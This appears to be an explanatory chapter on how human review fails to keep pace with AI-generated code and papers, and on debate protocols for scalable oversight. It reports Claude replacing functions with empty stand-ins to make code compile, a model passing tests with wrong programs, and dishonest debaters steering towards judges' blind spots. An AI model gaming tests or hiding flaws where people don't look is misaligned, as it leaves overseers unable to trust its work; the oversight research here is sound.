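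## What happens when producing work is cheaper than reading it?

In the search model, a reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth it. Many reviewers have to stop sooner because they receive more work than they have time to read.

Suppose a machine writes a line of text in w seconds and a person reads it in r seconds. Writing n lines takes w·n seconds and reading them takes r·n. Both times are O(n), and the checking ratio is w/r at every length, so the ratio depends only on the constants that big-O notation leaves out.

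When people did the writing, w was usually larger than r. In one recent project, copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at their fastest. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour, like Kemerer and Paulk's more careful reviewers, needs six and a half hours to read one minute of that output, so the checking ratio is 1/390.

When a team produces code faster than it can read it, the unread code piles up. Suppose ten people each spend 20 hours a week reading code at 200 lines an hour, for a total of 40,000 lines a week. If their AI agents write 100,000 lines a week, 60,000 go unread, and after a year the backlog is about 3.1 million lines. Clearing it would take the team 78 weeks even if the agents stopped writing. The team could keep up by reading 500 lines an hour, but would probably miss more defects.

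### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that contains them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

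The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At an illustrative 200 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 2,700 hours. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to read once, or two and a half years of full-time work. Sumner estimates that three engineers could have done the translation by hand in about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. A single careful reading of the change would therefore have taken almost as long as doing the job without AI. Claude took 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices.

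Nobody read the whole change. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, these tests compared Bun's behaviour with the expected result almost 1.4 million times. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change before another copy made corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

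Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process and changing the instructions when something went wrong. For example, when the task was to make the code compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He also read "a lot of the code" next to the original, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

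The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's `assert` in Zig always runs the code inside it, while its Rust replacement, `debug_assert!`, runs that code in test builds but not in the released program. One `debug_assert!` contained a necessary step, so a feature broke only in the released version. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference too.

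Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, had fallen out with Bun's team before the port and is sharply critical of the port itself. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million unreviewed lines when the same tests missed so many bugs in the Zig code.

The compiler now rejects many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss, which partly answers Kelley's objection. The objection still applies to other kinds of mistake, and the 19 regressions are only the ones that somebody has noticed. Bun was also unusually well suited to checking without reading because, unlike a new program, it had an old version that defined the right behaviour and tests that its developers had spent years writing.

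### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone adds them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

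The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He et al. compare developers with colleagues in the same month and, more cautiously, attribute an increase of 46% to AI.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. As a rough estimate from these medians, lines per reviewer grew about 3.6-fold.

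The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one comment written by a person, fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table combines these percentages with the 3.1-fold rise in volume to show what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

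| Kind of review | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, even though the share that received comments almost halved. The number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more without comment.

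Less review did not lead to a visible fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and give several reasons for caution:

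- Developers may have used AI for the safer changes.
- The share of reverts can fall simply because the total grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so developers undid more changes than before even though the share fell.
- Reverts and quick fixes don't capture defects that surface later, or code that becomes harder to maintain.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, which may take longer if nobody has read the code. The study also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

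These gains come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues regard them as an upper bound for the industry.

### Reviews elsewhere

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. The median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the three quarters up to June 2026.

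By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on pull requests with signs of AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. If the amount of code nearly tripled, the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reviewers there, like those in He and colleagues' company, seem to have written about as many comments as before and spread them over more code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved.

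The share of pull requests that received any human review changed much less in these repositories. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests per quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about half in 2024, although the fall was smaller among repositories that were active throughout.

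*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. For human-written ones, the share was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

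*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said that keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 47% said that they now more often do less thorough reviews than they want to, and 19% said that this happens less often. One developer said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

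Those who used AI to help with reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because people with the most to review are the most likely to try it.

### More code, few more releases

If people can't review and integrate code as fast as machines write it, we would expect much more code but only a little more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier.

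Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that people can install).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for human work. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally, the formula is:

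*output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

A is the amount of code from the previous stage and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises output by no more than 26% above its starting level.

Review may not be the only bottleneck, since someone also has to decide what to build, fix problems and manage the release. Developers can also put more changes into each release, so the number of releases may understate progress. The number of new apps has risen in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet.

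### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, all of them would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, leaving roughly 400 that someone would have to read.

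OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a related construction. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that the company also revised 14 others, for example to repair proofs or correct statements. OpenAI said it welcomed scrutiny and that research is iterative.

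That makes 17 manuscripts with known problems, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, because it counts only problems found in the first few days. The error rate could be much higher among manuscripts nobody has studied closely.

An independent group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for this work and called the mass release a show of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and the mathematician Terence Tao reposted its statement. Part of the complaint is that OpenAI decides how many manuscripts to publish, while other people have to do the work of reading them.

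### Limits at conferences

Conferences face the same problem with submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and the conference publicly lists the submissions with their authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of an author explaining it.

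The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The limit is five papers per author, so the total can still grow if more people submit or if each submits more papers. We don't know how many submissions there would have been without the rules.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, describes its 2027 rules as a way to "rate-limit" submissions. Each author may submit at most 20 papers, or only one if they have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

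### Reports to open-source projects

Volunteers maintain many of the programs that other software depends on, and anyone can send them a bug report or a proposed change. An AI system can write a convincing report in seconds, but a maintainer may need an hour or more to find out that the bug doesn't exist.

In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer software curl, ended the project's payments for finding security flaws after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. If checking a report takes 1.5 person-hours, finding each real vulnerability takes about 10 person-hours when 15% of reports are valid, and 30 when 5% are. The payments had encouraged speculative reports, because a wrong report took its sender almost no effort and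 a right one could earn thousands of dollars.

Other projects have restricted who can contribute. The developers of tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders in January 2026. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people a trusted member has vouched for. Gentoo, a version of Linux, has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024, though maintainers often can't tell whether someone used AI. Kelley reports that Zig received a surge of poor contributions just because people associated it with Bun and Claude.

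### What each response gives up

People have responded to the large volume of work in six main ways. The table gives an example of each and the extra human labor it would require if machines produced ten times as much work.

| Response | Example | Extra human work |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting submissions | ICLR's caps | none from authors who are already at the cap |
| Charging the author | STOC's videos | ten times as much for authors |
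| Sampling | audits of a fixed number of projects | none for auditors |
| Testing without reading | Bun's test suite | writing any new tests |
| Regenerating | Bun's translation process | improving the instructions and tests |
| Leaving work unread | a third of pull requests in He and colleagues' study | none until something goes wrong |

**Limiting submissions** excludes good work along with bad. An author limited to five submissions can choose the best five, so the average quality may rise. Limits hurt people without a reputation most. ICLR's one-paper limit is the same for a talented student with two good papers as for someone who submits machine-written papers in bulk. Tldraw's rule also turns away outsiders who would have fixed real bugs.

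**Requiring more work from the author**, such as a video explanation, makes each submission take human time again. If each video takes two hours to prepare, explaining all 722 manuscripts would take 1,444 hours, and the presenters would first have to understand them. Dwork and Naor's puzzles for deterring junk email work similarly, but an author can't meet this requirement by buying more computers. The requirement also burdens honest authors, and AI can write the script. Someone still has to check the result, because a clear explanation doesn't prove that it is right.

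In Newman and colleagues' survey, the strategies that developers found most helpful included moving work from reviewers to authors and to automatic checks before review. This addresses a common complaint, since 49% of the developers said that authors had become less likely to be able to explain their own changes, while 26% said they had become more likely to.

**Sampling** means checking a few pieces of work and drawing conclusions about the rest. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood an important part, the company would have to pause any release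 that depends on it until someone did.

As with the audits of drafts in the search model, the number of audits needed depends on how common failures are, not on how much work there is. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail and 459 if 1% would.

Sampling works for common problems but offers little protection against rare ones. If one project in 1,000 has a serious flaw and auditors pick 17 at random, they have a 1.7% chance of examining it. These audits test whether people understand the work, but a team can understand its work and still be wrong. No AI company has tried them yet.

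Reviewers can also choose what to read based on risk. About 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't rule out all memory errors. One person could read those lines in about 135 hours. But other kinds of mistakes can be anywhere in the code, and an AI system that knew which parts people read could put a flaw in a part they don't.

**Testing without reading** gives no assurance about behaviour that the tests don't cover. Tests are less reliable if the system has adapted to them, as when Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass simple tests with wrong programs. People also lose a way to learn how the program works. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers said that review felt less like a chance to mentor authors than it had before AI.

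**Regenerating** means asking the machine for a new version instead of reading and repairing the old one. The success of the Bun port led some programmers to see code as disposable. Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto as saying that "Rust is expendable" and that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

Generating more versions doesn't make the tests any better at distinguishing right from wrong. Suppose 20% of versions are right, and the tests pass every right version and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 28% of all versions pass, made up of 20% that are right and 8% that are wrong, so someone who keeps generating until a version passes has a 29% chance of ending up with a wrong one, however many attempts it takes. On a harder task, where only 2% of versions are right, 83% of those that pass are wrong. Each new version can also introduce mistakes that the old one didn't have.

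Leaving work unread is the right choice in the search model if errors are rare enough or do little enough harm, but people who read none of the work can't tell whether either is true. Organisations disagree about whether to allow unread code. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

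Unread work does less harm when people can wait to check it until they need it. A mathematician who wants to use one of OpenAI's results can read that manuscript and any others it depends on, and can ignore the rest. The risk grows if other manuscripts build on a result that nobody has checked, as happened with the sign error. Checking merged code is harder to postpone, because the code starts running whether or not anyone has read it.

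## Can a debate or proof protocol reduce what a person must read?

Anyone who reads only a sample of a piece of work, or none of it, risks missing a mistake. Theorists have looked for protocols that let a person judge the whole work correctly while reading very little of it. Most of these protocols use a second AI system to find mistakes, so the person only has to confirm them.

### Checking a single step

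Suppose an AI system, the *solver*, claims that 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 add up to 163. The protocol makes it write down every running total: 37, 68, 105, 163. Another system, the *critic*, tries to show that the answer is wrong by pointing to the step from 68 to 105. The judge adds 68 and 47, gets 115, and rejects the claim without looking at anything else.

This is called *cross-examination*, and it works for any computation made of small steps. Correct steps from the correct starting point lead to the correct answer, so if the answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. A critic that redoes the computation can find the first step where the results differ. If every step is right, any step the critic picks will pass. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict as long as the system arguing for the truth follows the protocol.

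In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages, to decide correctly whatever the dishonest side does. They prove that this is at most log₂(s) + 3 for a problem that a circuit with s gates can solve.

For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the solver writes down the output of every gate. The critic names one gate, which takes 40 bits. The judge reads those bits and the solver's values for that gate and its two inputs, 43 bits in all, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. At one bit a second, the judge finishes reading in 43 seconds, while reading all of the solver's values would take about 35,000 years. A circuit a thousand times as large adds only ten bits to what the judge reads.

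When a circuit has few layers, the debaters can use a protocol with a much shorter transcript. They work back from the output to one bit of the original input, which the judge reads. If the solver says that an AND gate gives 0, it must name an input to that gate that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, the critic must name an input to the OR gate that is 1, and so on. The judge reads at most one more bit than the circuit has layers, so a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates in 40 layers needs 41 queries and a transcript of 40 bits. The protocol doesn't help with a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because the resulting circuit has too many layers.

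If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, no protocol can let the judge read much less than log₂ n bits. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can consult fewer than 2^q different positions across all possible debates, so 2^q must be larger than n. Letting the judge choose at random and be wrong up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits. For an input of a million bits, the log₂ n limit is about 20 queries, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough. The number the judge needs in practice depends on the size of the circuit, as in the example with 43.

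### Harder problems

The main theorem of "Debate is efficient with your time", by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems whose debate query complexity is O(log n). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP. PSPACE/poly also gives the computer a help text of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. This class includes problems that no known circuit of polynomial size can solve.

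One half of the proof builds on a 2018 result by Irving and colleagues that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem by following a debate. Suppose the solver claims that a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps ends in a certain state. The solver writes down the state at the midpoint, and the critic picks the half it says is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 1,000 rounds only one step is left to check.

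The judge of that debate must still read a polynomial amount. In the new protocol, the solver also writes out every step of that judge's work, and the critic points to one faulty step. If the original judge's work amounts to a circuit of n³ gates and the input has 2²⁰ bits (about a million), the new judge reads 63 bits.

The other half of the proof shows the converse. If a judge reads only O(log n) bits, the judge's decision can depend on only polynomially many positions in the transcript. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never read, which makes the debate short enough for a computer with polynomial memory to determine the winner.

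### What the count leaves out

Debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads and leaves out the work of producing the rest. That work is feasible for 2⁴⁰ gates, where the solver's values fill 137 gigabytes and a computer that evaluates a billion gates a second needs about 18 minutes to compute them. In the example with n³ gates, the transcript of the judge's work has 2⁶⁰ bits, or 144 petabytes, roughly 700 times the length of the proof about Pythagorean triples.

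The judge also has to know what type of gate the critic chose and which two gates feed it. The theorem assumes that all parties know the whole circuit, and its count doesn't include looking this up. The solver must also be unable to change its values after the critic chooses a gate.

The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. That assumption is harmless for a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, because both can run it. But for the hardest PSPACE problems, the honest debater may have to know the state halfway through a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and no computer can run it that far.

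Finally, the theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. If each of the 43 lookups independently fails 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the verdict, only about 65% of verdicts (0.99⁴³) are safe.

Most of these failures help a dishonest solver. A judge who misreads one of the 40 bits that name the gate goes to the wrong gate. If the solver is honest, that gate is also correct, so the verdict doesn't change. An honest solver loses only when the judge misreads one of the last three bits, which happens at most 3% of the time. If a dishonest solver has entered a single false value, the wrong gate will look correct, and overall the judge accepts the false answer up to 35% of the time.

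Repetition can fix this if the judge's errors are independent. A judge who reads each of the 43 bits three times and takes the majority gets them all right 98.7% of the time, using 129 lookups. Doing the whole check three times and taking the majority verdict also uses 129 lookups, but is right only about 72% of the time under the same pessimistic assumption. Neither method helps a judge who has misunderstood how the gates are numbered, because that judge looks up the same wrong gate every time.

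A computer can look up 43 bits without mistakes, so no person needs to do it. People are needed when a step requires judgement.

### Human judgements as queries

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released in 2023, applies cross-examination to such work. The solver carries out a task of T steps and predicts what a person would say at each step that requires human judgement. A person gives a real judgement only after the critic points to one step. If people's answers are always the same, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest side needs only about T·log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

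A contract of 1,000 clauses has about 500,000 pairs of clauses, so checking every pair for conflicts, at two minutes each, would take a person nearly 17,000 hours. In a doubly-efficient debate, the solver writes down a verdict for each pair, the critic names the pair it disputes, and a person reads only those two clauses, which takes two minutes. To stop the solver from adjusting its answers, the judge can question separate copies of the model that haven't seen the rest of the debate.

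The classical theorems that let a weak judge check a single untrusted prover do not hold when part of the checking rule is a person's opinion, so the protocol needs a critic.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to answer these queries while the models are in training. After training, the two models still debate but consult nobody, and users trust the solver's output unless the critic objects. People then read nothing to check the output, and the assurance depends on how well training worked.

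### How long does one judgement take?

The theory measures a query by its length and counts it as one step. The paper's main example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to judge whether a particular study has clear methodological flaws. Somebody has to read the study to do that, which takes about 20 minutes for 5,000 words at 250 words a minute, not counting time to think about the statistics.

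Experts may also disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the protocol has the solver predict what share of people would see one, for example three quarters. If the critic objects, many people answer the question, and the solver wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to its prediction. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 people, or 128 hours of reading for a single disputed step.

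The version with a proof needs far more than that. It assumes that the task is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probabilities of people's answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K·δ. K is small for an average over a population, but very large for determining whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single changed answer flips the result.

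The number of judgements is proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge collects 192·d²·log 100 judgements, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million, which at a minute each would take 332,000 hours, or 166 years of full-time work. People could carry out the task once without a debate using at most T judgements, so the protocol saves human work only for tasks of more than about 20 million steps.

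A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a practical protocol could require less judging. But much of the judging is needed because the proof requires high precision. The solver could shade every prediction slightly in the same direction, so the judge has to detect a discrepancy of 1/600. Estimating a share that precisely takes about 350,000 answers with ordinary statistics. When nearly everyone would give the same answer, the simpler version applies and one judgement can be enough.

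### Flaws that nobody can locate

In doubly-efficient debate, the solver must write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, even though nobody will check most of them. This may not be possible for some conclusions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics that a system has learned from very many examples.

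One alternative is to break a claim into subclaims and debate only one of them. The solver breaks that subclaim down further, and so on, until a person can judge what is left, so the debaters never have to write out the whole argument. This works if the critic can always tell which subclaim is false.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for debate to fail, which they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A solver can build an argument with a flaw that nobody, perhaps not even the solver, can locate. Take a 250-digit number that is secretly the product of two 125-digit primes. The solver claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false. The critic can run a quick test and learn that the number isn't prime, but to find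 the false claim it has to factor the number, which took about 2,700 core-years for RSA-250. If it picks a range at random instead, it finds the false claim on average once in a million debates.

In this example, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument. The problem is more serious for questions without such a test. Two debaters of equal ability may both suspect that an argument is wrong, and the dishonest one still wins because its opponent can't locate the error.

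*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks the claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability to dispute, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. The prover can hardly show that any of these figures is too low, but together they leave considerable doubt about the whole claim.

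A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a true claim by very slightly lowering the probability it assigns to each subclaim. So the guarantee covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift a little. An argument that needs all of a million statements to be true is not stable, so the protocol gives no guarantee for it, whether its conclusion is true or false.

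### Arguments that can survive a mistake

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Suppose that a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the solver says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the solver's 66 statements are false. A critic that doesn't know which ones are false can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding a false one.

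If the solver says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, correcting one false statement could overturn the majority, and a random pick has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The rules therefore let the critic object that the argument is too sensitive, and the solver then loses. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to demand that any argument relying on fuzzy human judgement not be this sensitive.

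They measure sensitivity by weighting the subclaims so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. When only 50 support it, ρ is 50. The critic picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, so if the conclusion is wrong, each pick finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

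If each subclaim rests on subclaims of its own and the top claim is false, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels of 99 subclaims, there are 970,299 questions at the bottom. One debate exposes a false top claim at least 1.7% of the time, and 268 debates expose it with 99% probability. With five levels, there are 9.5 billion questions at the bottom, and reaching 99% takes about 4,100 debates.

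Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for judgements and can't look inside them. Their bound has an explicit constant, unlike most bounds in complexity theory. Getting the right answer with 99% probability takes at least 0.98·ρ^d judgements, or 58 for the three-level example.

The 58 includes judgements that the critic predicts for itself. A critic that predicts people well could search using its own predictions and send a person only the statement it believes is false. If people instead answer all 268 questions with a 1% error rate, an honest solver would have a 93% chance of losing at least one of the 268 debates. Requiring two more people to confirm each rejection adds only a handful of judgements and cuts this chance to about 0.03%, provided that the three people err independently.

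Li and colleagues' protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate. The same honest strategy works on every question and against every opponent, whereas the guarantees of prover–estimator debate hold only on average over many questions, and the honest side's best reply in that debate may depend on its opponent's strategy.

The contract is a bad case for both protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose legal documents as an example because a single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An argument that a contract is sound because all 1,000 clauses are sound has a ρ of 1,000, so the critic can object that it is too sensitive. Cross-examination works on the contract only if the critic can find the bad clause.

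### One prover instead of two

Every debate protocol relies on two systems of similar ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a person could check a single AI system with few judgements and no opponent. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out for computations in general. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

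Chen and colleagues construct protocols for two special cases. In one, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. The verifier can then spot-check, and the version that needs the fewest judgements uses a number proportional to 1/ε.

Spot checks alone aren't enough, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In the caffeine review, the solver chooses which studies to analyse based on which ones it judged sound. A dishonest solver could answer each question correctly while asking the wrong questions. The solver therefore commits to all its questions and answers at the start, using a kind of checksum, and then proves that each question follows from the earlier answers. A computer can check these proofs, so people need only answer the sampled questions.

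The other case needs only one query, and applies when the source of answers is a polynomial of low degree. One can convert any finite database into such a polynomial, though the verifier may then have to query a point that combines many of the entries. Software can calculate the value at that point, but a person who has judged thousands of contracts cannot judge a mathematical mixture of them. This case therefore suits checks against a database better than checks against human judgement.

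In the three-level argument with 970,299 questions, a false claim at the top needs at least 17³, or 4,913, false answers at the bottom, so ε is about 0.5%.

| Protocol | Judgements for a 99% chance of exposing a false claim | Who locates the mistake | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers everything | 970,299 | the person | time |
| Doubly-efficient debate, when people always agree | 1 | the critic, after up to 970,299 predictions | a critic that can find the mistake |
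| Li and colleagues | 268, from people or the critic's predictions | random sampling | a stable argument |
| Chen and colleagues | about 900, if the hidden constant is that of plain sampling | random sampling | a robust computation, fixed in advance |

Li and colleagues' protocol needs fewer judgements than plain sampling because the critic looks only at the subclaims that the conclusion depends on. The figures are based on the assumption that human judges are never wrong.

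### Judges who are wrong in predictable ways

A person who answers at random 1% of the time does little harm, because asking several people removes most of the noise. According to "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate", random errors should also average out during training. The paper's concern is systematic errors, which a judge makes every time the same question comes up, and it lists as an open problem how low the rate of these errors must be.

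Cross-examination makes these errors more dangerous because a debater chooses the question. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 steps and the judge is always wrong about the same 100, or 1%. A dishonest solver can place its false step among those 100 and win every time. A dishonest critic can also object to a correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. An average error rate of 1% can therefore become 100% on the one question the judge answers. The protocol assumes that debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and they need that same ability to find these steps.

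In a 2026 paper that Carro and colleagues summarise, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, which they call *judge hacking*. In the abstract of his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris describes how debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges.

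Random sampling stops the critic from choosing the question, but the solver still has some influence because it writes the subclaims. If it can phrase them freely, it can choose ones that people tend to misjudge. It has little room to do this when the list is fixed, as with the published papers on a subject.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead requires the whole procedure that uses the answers to tolerate errors. Enough sampling can deal with noise, but the procedure must be able to tolerate whatever systematic errors remain. This requirement is close to the robustness that Chen and colleagues assume, which a contract lacks if a single comma can ruin it.

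Voudouris proposes using juries. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong about a question, the majority is wrong only 8% of the time. But if a common misconception gives each juror a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, so the jury does worse than one person. A jury protects against mistakes that individual jurors make, but a dishonest debater can still look for questions that most people get wrong.

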